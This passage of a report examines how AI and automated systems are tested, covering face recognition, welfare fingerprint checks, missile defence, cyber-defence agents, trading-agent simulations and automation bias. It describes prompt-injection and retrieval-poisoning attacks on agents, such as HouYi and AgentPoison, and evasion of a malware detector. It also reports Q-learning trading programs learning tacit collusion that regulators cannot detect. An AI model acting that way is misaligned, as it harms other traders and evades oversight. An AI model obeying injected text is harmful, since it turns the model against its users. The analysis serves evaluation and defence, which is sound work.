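All three figures are low, and all are based on the same ten mistakes. The first is the right one for judging how often the cameras disturb passers-by, and the second for deciding how much an officer should trust an alert. The third is less useful because it leaves out correct alerts that did not lead to an arrest.

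None of them shows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. The force could measure that only by sending known people past the cameras. Judging the benefit also requires the number of scans. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million scans in 2025, or about three per 10,000 scans.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and said that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Whether this imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was half and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 percent of the time. If the share was 30 percent, this would happen about 0.2 percent of the time. The force's claim is therefore plausible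 only if its cameras were mostly in places where about half of the passers-by were Black, or if something else made the ten alerts unrepresentative, such as one person triggering several of them.

### Wrongful rejection in India

Most of the false matches described so far would put an innocent person under suspicion. In a welfare system, a false non-match can leave a family without food. India's government sells subsidised grain through ration shops, and many states require a household member to prove their identity with a fingerprint. This one-to-one check compares the person's fingerprint with the one stored under their Aadhaar (national identity) number.

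Fingerprint software does very well in the laboratory. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that one company's algorithm missed only 0.1 percent of people in a search of 1.6 million index-finger records. Besides accurate software, a ration shop that checks fingerprints needs a working reader, a network connection and a correct record linking the customer to the household. Repeated attempts help if the errors are random, but a customer whose fingers are worn smooth by manual work may fail every time.

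In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar measured the effects of the fingerprint requirement in a programme serving about 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand. The government introduced the requirement in randomly chosen areas first, so other differences between areas are unlikely to explain the results.

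The requirement alone did not reduce how much grain went missing before reaching customers. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10 percent of their benefits. The government later used the shops' electronic records to decide how much new grain to send them. Much less grain then went missing, but legitimate customers also received significantly less. This second change was not randomised in the same way, so the evidence about it is weaker.

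The loss fell on people with missing paperwork, whom a perfect fingerprint reader would also have turned away, so the 10 percent is not a reader's error rate. A test of the matching software alone would have missed this harm. The study is strong evidence about Jharkhand's rules at the time, but a state that let shopkeepers accept another form of identification might get quite different results.

### Forged and synthetic faces

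The false match rates above come from strangers who were not trying to deceive anyone. A fraudster can choose a victim who looks similar, show the camera a picture or mask of the victim, or replace the camera's signal with a fake video. Grother points out that faces are especially easy to copy because people post photos of themselves on social media and company websites. Fingerprints and irises are harder to obtain.

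NIST tests defences against such attacks separately. One test covers morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. If a passport office accepts a morph, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. More accurate face recognition does not necessarily solve this, because the morph resembles both people.

Software that examines only the suspicious picture can work well if its developers trained it on morphs made with the same program. Grother reports that this accuracy does not carry over to morphing methods missing from its training data, which is a case of distribution shift. Comparing the picture with a new photograph of the traveller works more generally, because the software can look for signs of a second identity rather than traces left by one program. But this requires a live photograph that the authorities can trust, and an office that accepts applications by post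 does not have one.

Detectors of wholly synthetic faces have the same difficulty, since new generators appear constantly and many are public and produce high-quality pictures. A bank should therefore be wary of any single detection rate. A detector that catches 99 percent of fakes from today's familiar generators might catch far fewer from a generator released next month, and criminals can choose which one to use.

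### Why accurate software still leads to wrongful arrests

Suppose that police run 100,000 searches a year and that the culprit is in the database in 60,000 of them. The software puts him first in 99.9 percent of these, or 59,940. In the other 40,000 searches he is not in the database, so if the software has no threshold, every person it puts first is innocent. If officers wrongly arrest one in 1,000 of those people, 40 innocent people will go to jail, although a laboratory could truthfully call the software 99.9 percent accurate. (The numbers are invented.)

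Grother makes the same point when he puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in such searches at 100 percent. The relevant error rate is then the combined rate of the algorithm and the reviewer, but NIST's tests measure only the algorithm. A better algorithm would have prevented few of the 40 arrests, and might even have found more convincing lookalikes.

A high threshold would remove many of these candidates, but also some culprits. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5 percent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one. Algorithms have improved since then, but police still have to work with whatever picture a camera took. An operator may also be able to change the threshold. Grother describes a Clearview AI search that returns nothing at first, but the operator can then lower the threshold and get two weaker leads.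 Either might be the culprit, but the error rate measured in the laboratory at the original threshold no longer applies.

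## Staged tests of missile defence and cyber defence

One intercept test of America's homeland missile defence costs $200 million to $300 million, and the Pentagon has run only 20 since 1999. By contrast, a laboratory can run thousands of face searches for very little money. Cyber defences are also much cheaper to test than missile defences, because organisers can plant as many flaws in a program as they like. In both missile and cyber tests, the organisers know the right answer in advance, so they can count every miss, but they also choose the attack.

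### Twenty intercept tests

The United States built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system to stop a small attack by intercontinental missiles, mainly from North Korea. The system has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle, which steers into the warhead in space and destroys it by the force of the collision.

The table groups the results in the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) and adds a successful test from December 2023.

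| Period | Tests | Hits | Causes of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to October 2002 | 7 | 5 | Sensor cooling failed; kill vehicle did not separate from its booster |
| December 2002 to February 2005 | 3 | 0 | Kill vehicle did not separate; software setting prevented launch; silo arm did not retract |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 | |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 | Kill vehicle and sensors performed poorly; guidance error; kill vehicle did not separate |
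| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 | |

That makes 12 hits in 20 tests, but the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11. The difference is a September 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. Michael Gilmore, a later director of the Pentagon's test office, called this "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The agency's summary claimed 12 hits in 19 attempts by August 2021, although its list up to then shows 11 hits and 8 misses. One can reach the agency's figure by counting two interceptors fired at one target in 2019 as two hits and leaving out a 2004 launch that was only meant to collect data. Depending on how these tests are counted, the success rate ranges from 55 to 63 percent.

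The early tests provide little evidence about today's system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) notes that the first ten used prototypes launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, over the horizon from the radars that would guide a real intercept. The ten tests since then produced seven hits by the agency's scoring, including the last four. Four straight hits are encouraging, but a system with a true success rate of only 47 percent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving them.

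### What the defenders knew beforehand

The American Physical Society describes the missile defence tests as scripted and designed for success. For every successful intercept, the organisers had picked a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to distinguish them by brightness. In a realistic test, by the Pentagon's own standard, the organisers would not announce when the target would launch.

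Only two tests used a target with intercontinental range. One was the 2019 test, which Wasserbly, in *MDA*, describes as the first to fire two interceptors at the same target. No test has sent several missiles at the system at once. The 2023 target was an intermediate-range missile. It carried countermeasures, but the agency did not disclose which ones, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*.

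Engineers have good reasons to begin with easy tests, and these tests exposed real faults. But at least six of the eight misses happened because a part failed, such as a cooling system or a silo arm, and not because of decoys. The success rate therefore mostly measures whether the equipment works, and is little evidence of whether it can find a warhead that an enemy has tried to hide.

### Telling a warhead from a balloon

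After a missile's engines burn out, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes along with the spent final stage and other debris. With no air to slow lightweight objects, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An enemy can release many balloons that look like warheads, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. The kill vehicle's sensors first detect the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds.

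Telling warheads from decoys is a classification problem with a threshold, like a face search, but a false alarm uses up interceptors. The American Physical Society expects commanders to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four each, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 objects, so a single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing balloons could exhaust the supply.

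The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is more positive about the system. Its assessment for the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, reports that the system has demonstrated an ability to defend the country from "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures", provided that all the radars and satellites are working. The physicists largely agree, but they object to relying on the system against anything harder, such as ten missiles launched within minutes of each other.

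Simulations could in principle cover the attacks that are too expensive to stage, but their accuracy depends on the data used to build them. DOT&E reports that enemies are developing missiles faster than the agency can build realistic targets and models of them. The agency had been developing a detailed simulation of the whole defence but stopped funding it in 2024, and DOT&E says that nobody can fully assess the system without one. In *Missile Defense* (2024), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also found that the agency was testing the next generation of interceptors with simulations that did not fully represent how crews would use the interceptors.

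### How many warheads get through

If each interceptor succeeds with probability p, and n interceptors succeed or fail independently, the chance that a warhead gets past all of them is

(1 − p)^n

The American Physical Society's count gives p = 11/20, or 0.55. A warhead would then get past four interceptors 0.45⁴ ≈ 4 percent of the time. If ten warheads each faced four interceptors, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent, and the defenders would have only four interceptors left.

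The 4 percent figure is very uncertain. Eleven hits in 20 tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 32 to 77 percent, so the chance of a missile getting past four interceptors would range from about 22 percent down to 0.3 percent.

Whether interceptors fail independently matters even more. Suppose that in one attack in five (an invented figure), something defeats every interceptor, such as a design flaw or a decoy that they all mistake for the warhead. Each interceptor must then succeed about 69 percent of the time in the other attacks to keep its overall success rate at 55 percent.

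| Interceptors fired at one warhead | Leakage if failures are independent | Leakage with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 4% | 21% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 20% |

Interceptors beyond the fourth hardly help, because they cannot reduce the leakage below 20 percent. Against ten warheads, the chance that at least one gets through would fall slightly, from 34 to 27 percent, but all ten would get through in one attack in five.

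The actual test record shows signs of shared causes. Interceptors twice missed three times in a row, and the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in 2000, 2002 and 2013, though the agency's list does not show whether the fault was the same each time. A rarer shared flaw might never appear in testing. If a flaw disabled every interceptor on one occasion in 50, a series of 20 tests would have a two in three chance of not revealing it.

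### Interception rates claimed in war

Wars have provided many more targets than tests, and enemies chose the attacks, but the reported rates depend heavily on what people count. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The American Physical Society's sources suggest that about half failed by themselves, ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away to be counted. That leaves 40 to 50 interceptions:

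- 67 to 83 percent of the 60 missiles that kept flying (the physicists' own estimate is 60 to 80 percent)
- 33 to 42 percent of all the missiles Iran fired

An official could also truthfully claim that 92 percent of the missiles had missed their targets, which would give the defenders credit for Iran's faulty missiles. Claims about Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, vary in the same way. Its claimed success rate is 80 to 90 percent for the rockets it engages, but only 40 to 45 percent for all those fired at the area it protects.

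The American claims for 2025 and 2026 are less precise. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in April 2026 that the Iranian attacks of June 2025 and March 2026 "were defeated". Collins (2026) says that the defences, many of which his agency developed, saved thousands of lives and that the network performed exactly as intended, but gives no percentages. Six weeks before this testimony, the drone at Port Shuaiba had killed six American soldiers without setting off an alarm.

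An independent judgement of Patriot's performance in Ukraine would be more useful, but DOT&E does not have the Army's data on it. DOT&E says only that Patriot showed "some capability" when Iran fired a salvo at an American base in Qatar in June 2025.

Even a reliable wartime figure would be weak evidence about defending the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that successes against Iranian missiles do not show that the planned national shield would work. An intercontinental warhead travels more than twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired at Israel. Patriot and most Israeli interceptors also work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys. Stopping 80 percent of conventional missiles may save many lives, but if the missiles were nuclear, the remaining 20 percent could still destroy several cities. In the same month as Collins's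 statement, testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) by officials promoting the Golden Dome programme described the existing homeland defence as limited and its effectiveness as "eroding".

### A learned model on an early-warning radar

Missile defence testing has included at least one machine-learning model. Advanced Object Classification, software that helps large early-warning radars identify what they are tracking, contains 37 algorithms and involves machine learning, according to DefenseScoop. The US Missile Defense Agency tried it on a radar in Alaska in June 2025, during a flight test in which the homeland system tracked a realistic target and simulated an intercept without launching an interceptor.

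Collins called the software "a huge success" and said the agency was arranging to install it at all its early-warning radar sites. He did not say how many objects it classified, how many it got wrong or whether the target released decoys. DOT&E did not observe the test. One success against one target cannot establish an error rate. Distribution shift is a particular danger because developers cannot train a model on decoys that an enemy has never flown.

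Golden Dome has no comparable record yet. Collins promises tests at least every quarter and wants to use AI to help allocate weapons during large attacks. The first two flight tests of the complete new interceptor are due in 2029, a year before it is supposed to enter service.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In a public competition that ended in August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, challenged teams to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code for the seven finalists' systems to find. Together, the systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11.

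These results show that AI can do useful defensive work cheaply. The real flaws are especially good evidence because nobody planted them for the systems to find. But the totals combine all seven systems, so a company that bought only one would probably find fewer flaws.

A repair that stops an attack can also break something else. Organisers can check for this by running the program's existing tests, but those cover only what somebody thought to check, as CrowdStrike's did before its 2024 outage. With only 43 repairs, the true rate of faulty repairs could be as high as about 7 percent even if all 43 were flawless. At that rate, a company that let such a system install 1,000 repairs unsupervised might have to deal with 70 faulty ones.

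### Testing an agent that sorts alerts

An agent that sorts security alerts needs a different kind of test, because in ordinary use nobody may look again at an alert the agent has closed. The company could then miss an attack without learning of the mistake. Testers can plant attacks among harmless events and check which attacks the agent dismisses.

The mix of events matters, though, because of the base-rate effect described earlier. An agent might pass on 98 percent of real attacks and 2 percent of harmless alerts. In a test where half of all alerts are attacks, 98 percent of the alerts it passes on would be real. In a company where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, only about 5 percent would be. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates.

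Testing only the underlying language model would miss much of what goes wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of agents working together and traced most failures to poor specifications and coordination rather than to the model's ability. A security company that assigns one agent to investigate and another to disconnect machines could easily have the same problems, although the agents in the study were not defending networks.

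### When an opponent shapes the input

Detectors that do well on ordinary malicious files can do very badly when someone tries to fool them. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber tested a machine-learning model that Cylance used to detect malware. The testers added harmless material from a video game to a sample of 384 malicious files, and nearly 90 percent of them got past the model. The files were just as dangerous as before, but the model had learned to associate the added material with safe programs.

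Agents have a similar weakness, because they read text that strangers can write. In tests, a prompt injection attack called HouYi worked against 31 of 36 applications built on language models. In tests of another attack, AgentPoison, researchers altered less than 0.1 percent of the documents an agent could consult, and the agent retrieved the altered material more than 80 percent of the time. The attacks date from 2023 and 2024, and neither targeted a security product, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's defensive agents. The tests do show that an attacker may need to control very little of what an agent reads.

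A product that resists every attack in a test may still fail against a later attack, because attackers can adapt. A criminal can often buy the same detector as the victim and privately alter a file until the detector no longer flags it. North Korea cannot practise on American interceptors in this way. But the American Physical Society thinks North Korea might be able to use a laboratory on the ground to test, unobserved, balloons that hide a warhead. The United States could then see these balloons on radar for the first time during an attack.

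## Experiments with trading algorithms and language-model investors

Researchers use small artificial markets to study how AI traders react to a crash, because they cannot crash a real stock market. In an artificial market they know the true value of every share and can run the same hour hundreds of times. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment language models copied other traders less than human professionals did, and in another, language models crashed a market together within minutes.

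### A guessing game about one share

Economists have long used a game designed by Cipriani and Guarino to study herding in its strict sense, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. Two economists in the Federal Reserve system, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated it with language models. The game works like this:

1. A computer sets the value of a share at either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and keeps it secret.
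2. Each of eight players decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing if they receive a good signal, and what to do if they receive a bad one. The signals are right 70 percent of the time.
3. The computer picks one player, reveals that player's actual signal to them alone, and carries out the decision. The others see the trade but not the signal.
4. The computer adjusts the price, and the game continues until all eight have traded.

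In the first version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so players always do best by following their own signal. For example, after one purchase raises the price from 50 to 70, a player with a bad signal should value the share at 50 and sell, while a player with a good signal should value it at 84 and buy.

In the second version, the computer sets prices as though most traders knew nothing, so the price moves slowly and is only about 58 after two purchases. The next player knows that the earlier buyers were probably well informed, and can work out that the share is worth about 69 even if their own signal is bad. The most profitable choice is therefore to herd, buying whatever their own signal.

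Cipriani and Guarino's players were 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The last column of the table shows a variation in which they told the models when herding was best.

| Share of decisions | Professionals, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | Professionals, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment | Models with advice, slow adjustment |
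|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one signal, sat out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 59% |

The models relied on their own signals more than the professionals did, largely because they failed to learn from other players' trades. In about 63 percent of their written explanations, they valued the share from their own signal alone. After the last four players had sold, one agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52, reasoning that the share still had a 30 percent chance of being worth 100. The models never herded in the slow version, where herding would have been the best choice in 37 percent of decisions.

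Hansen and Lee write that the models herd when guided to maximise profit, but their prompt explicitly told each model when to follow the herd. With this advice the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, although herding was best in 82 percent. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75 percent, and Nova Pro never did. Asking the models only to act as professional traders who maximise profits changed little, and so did offering them a million pounds for each unit of the game's currency.

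Making red the good signal and green the bad one had a large effect on some models, though it should not have mattered. Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. A trading system could make a similar mistake if a familiar kind of news suddenly meant the opposite of what it usually does.

Longer games and extra sessions gave much the same results. But all four models are old by 2026 standards, and the prompt named the London university laboratory that ran the original experiment, so the models may have recognised a published study from their training data.

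### Leaving a fund before it fails

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin, compares two kinds of AI investor in the same situation. Each investor holds shares in a fund and must decide whether to withdraw. Withdrawing pays a small but certain return. Staying may pay more, but it pays nothing if the fund fails.

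If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do, and if the investments are good enough, it survives even if everyone leaves. Between these extremes, each investor's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do, as in the model of runs described earlier. The fund then survives if the investors all expect one another to stay, and fails if they all expect a run.

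The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much each action pays. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and then moves the estimate some way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate a sets how far the estimate moves. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then never sits on any stove again, even a cold one.

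In a hypothetical example, staying pays $110 with a 95 percent chance and nothing otherwise, an average of $104.50, while withdrawing always pays $100. If a program starts with an accurate estimate for staying and has a learning rate of 0.2, one failure lowers its estimate to $83.60, so it switches to withdrawing and stops collecting evidence about staying. It would need five good results in a row to bring the estimate back above $100, which would take about 100 rounds if it tried staying only once in 20. Another failure could undo the progress. The effects of bad luck therefore last much longer than those of good luck, because a program that overestimates staying keeps doing it and soon corrects the mistake.

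The language models behaved differently. They never withdrew when the fund was strong, but when its strength was in the middle range, some withdrew and others stayed, although the models were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used another language model to analyse the models' written reasoning and found that it contained different predictions about what the other investors would do.

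Identical models can predict different outcomes because theory allows both a run and calm, the prompt gave no reason to prefer either, and a language model's output is partly random. If each of ten copies independently had an even chance of predicting a run, all ten would make the same prediction only about 0.2 percent of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models' beliefs more alike, because they now had some reason to choose one option over another. The Q-learning programs did not respond to such information because they had learned only from payoffs. The evidence about beliefs is less direct than the evidence about withdrawals, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision.

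### Collusion without communication

Q-learning programs can also learn to profit at other people's expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several such programs have better information about a share than everyone else. If they all trade aggressively on that information, they quickly correct the price and their profits shrink, but if they all hold back, the price stays wrong for longer and each earns more. The programs learned to hold back without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

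Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways in which this happens. One is a threat of retaliation. If the price moves more than expected, as it would if a rival had traded aggressively, each program trades aggressively for a while too. In an invented example, trading aggressively earns a program an extra $30 on the first day but costs it $20 a day while the others retaliate, so two days of retaliation outweigh the gain. The threat works only if outsiders do little random trading, because otherwise a program cannot distinguish a rival's trades from noise. It also requires that prices do not already reflect most of what the informed traders know.

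The other way resembles the hot stove effect and involves no threat. Aggressive trading exposes a program to larger losses when random trades move the price against it. After an unlucky loss, the program abandons aggressive trading and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't collect the data that would show the loss was bad luck. If all the programs learn in the same biased way, they all settle on cautious trading and share the extra profit. This can happen even when random trading is heavy or prices are efficient, the conditions under which retaliation fails.

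Regulators who look for messages between traders would find none in either kind of collusion, and where it comes from shared bias, they would find no strategy of punishment either. Hansen and Lee describe collusion as strategic and deliberate coordination, which fits the retaliation but not the shared bias. Requiring firms to use different learning methods might break up collusion that comes from shared bias, but would be hard to enforce.

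Anand and colleagues point out that collusion is a "win-win" for the programs involved, whereas the programs acting as fund investors in their own study all lose by rushing to withdraw. The same kind of bias can therefore increase programs' profits in one market and reduce them in another.

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned of this risk, citing simulated trading programs that learned to collude without communicating, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned of collusion by trading agents in November 2026. Neither warning establishes that trading programs have colluded in a real market.

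### Fifteen trading schemes and one fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports the most alarming results. It first reviews 15 academic designs for trading systems built on language models. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to answer. In TradingAgents, a popular design, one decision took more than four minutes. No paper described both recording the source of a news item and confirming the item with a second source.

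Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the language model. The code for one, QuantAgent, lacked the risk-monitoring agent that its paper describes. Another, ContestTrade, runs model-written code directly on the user's computer, so an attacker might be able to take over the machine by planting a headline.

These ratings cover only what the designers wrote down, not safeguards that a company could add before using a design. None of the published code can place a real order. Ratings based on the papers matched ratings based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases. A language model that repeated the assessment disagreed with the human experts on 53 percent of judgements.

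Wang and Saxena then tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each one 300 shares and a series of market situations, some with an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Luna sold in 77 percent of the cases with the report, and the other two sold every time. They nearly always sold all their shares.

The researchers used these answers to control hundreds of agents in a simulated market for a share worth $100. Other traders knew the true value and bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price fell below it. An ordinary program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore have pushed the price down by about $2.50, and the price fell by $2.60. Four hundred agents together owned the same number of shares, but after the headline they tried to sell about 112,000 of them within four minutes,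 or 470 a second. That alone would have pushed the price down by almost $6, but it fell by almost $10 because each trade also moved the price further when the market was volatile.

The headline caused a crash of at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 percent of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The table shows the average fall with 400 agents.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
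|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Moderate sale by an outside program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Larger sale, about the size of the 2010 crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna did not sell merely because the price was falling, so it could start a crash but not deepen one. DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its shares had already lost money, which worsened crashes that others had started.

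In simulations with 200 or 400 agents, a version of the trading pause that American exchanges apply to shares in large companies never triggered after the headline. The pause depends on how far the price moves from its average over the previous five minutes, and because the agents sold over four minutes, the average fell too. A simple rule that froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall reduced the average drop from about 9.6 to 1.1 percent. Like most sensitive alarms, it also triggered when it wasn't needed, stopping DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour.

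Loss limits worked when they halted an agent, but not when they made it sell. When each agent had to sell after losing 3 percent, the share lost more than half its value after 400 of 450 shocks. The rule was meant to protect each investor, but it caused the chain of forced sales described earlier.

The simulated agents were much simpler than the 15 designs, so the simulation did not test any of those designs. The crash rate also depended heavily on timing. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13 percent of runs, while 600 agents caused one in 97 percent.

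### Why the results on herding conflict

Hansen and Lee tested for herding in the strict sense, where traders copy one another. When Wang and Saxena's agents sold on the headline, each acted on its own information, which was the same for all of them, rather than copying the others.

This difference in market design probably explains most of the conflict. In the guessing game, each player gets a separate signal that is wrong 30 percent of the time. The chance that eight such signals are all wrong is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. If all eight players read the same signal, the chance is 30 percent. A model that relies on its own information therefore makes a market steadier when traders know different things, but not when they all read the same false report. Hansen and Lee's suggestion that AI might reduce bubbles depends on traders having different information.

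The type of model also matters. The fund experiment is the best evidence, because Q-learning programs and language models had the same choice and the same goals but behaved very differently. The Q-learning result also fits the theory, discussed earlier, that AI investors might pull out of a healthier market than people would. The language-model result fits it less well, because the models reached different conclusions where the theory predicts they would agree.

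A prompt's effect depends on what it asks for. Hansen and Lee's personalities, which included a robo-advisor and a human driven partly by greed and fear, made almost no difference, but all of them still aimed to maximise profit. Wang and Saxena assigned five different investment styles. Agents told to buy and hold, or to look for undervalued shares, kept their shares after the headline. The proportion of runs in which 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash fell from 92 to 4 percent, but with 400 agents every run still crashed. Asking Luna to act as a momentum trader, who buys rising shares and sells falling ones, made it deepen falls it had previously ignored.

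None of the four studies varied the model, the prompt and the sharing of information separately in one market, so their results don't show how much each contributes. The models also differ in age, and newer ones may reason better about other traders.

### The Bank of England's simulations

In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to test the risks from AI. Reuters reported that the work would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs. The Bank was answering the committee's complaint that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

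Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports further details given in June by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They were also considering whether markets need a switch that could limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash.

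By November the work was called Project Logos and used AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the project but reports no results. In October the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

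The four studies leave the most doubt about the project's question on design. A useful first experiment would keep the models and prompts fixed and change only how much of their information the agents share.

### From the laboratory to a real market

The mechanisms in these experiments are more likely to apply to real markets than the numbers are. In both real and simulated markets, buyers have less time to arrive when many traders sell everything within the same few minutes. But the number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on how much others are willing to buy. In a simulated market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents instead of 300.

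Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026, so 1,500 would be about 1 percent of them. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 hold the same share and use the same model, which is unlikely on an ordinary day but less so for a very popular share.

Some features of the simulation probably exaggerate the danger. Professional trading software usually divides a large order into smaller ones. When Wang and Saxena's agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did. American brokers must also block orders that exceed preset limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

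Other features make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its value traders are given the share's true value, $100, and always come back to buy. In a real panic nobody knows the right price, and buyers may leave, as they did in 2010. With half as many value traders, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the price fall from the largest shock to 32 percent.

Language models can also recognise when a test is based on a past event. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the false report of an attack on the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases, and most of its other answers named the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96 percent of cases. A bank that tested its agents only on famous crises could therefore greatly overestimate how well they would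 handle a new one.

The Q-learning results may not apply to real markets, because the programs practise in a market whose rules stay the same. Real markets change, which might prevent collusion. However, a firm would normally train such a program in a simulation before giving it money, and the program could continue any collusion it learned there.

Few professional investors yet trade the way these experiments assume. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5 percent of asset managers gave AI full or partial authority over investment recommendations or trades. Human traders interviewed by St. Clair for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Retail brokers may be able to supply better evidence sooner, because their records could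 show whether accounts run by the same model sell the same share within minutes of a false report, and whether accounts run by people do so less often.

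## Experiments on human supervision and on crisis escalation

Nobody supervised the agents in those simulated markets, but most police and military systems rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers have measured how often people catch such mistakes when identifying aircraft or comparing faces. They have also tested how readily language models choose force when put in charge of imaginary countries or asked to advise leaders.

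### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected reliance on AI to rise with experience and then fall. They thought people who know nothing about AI would be sceptical of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would recognise its limits. They tested this in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia.

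Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

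*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results that followed the expected curve. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study is weak evidence about real experts.

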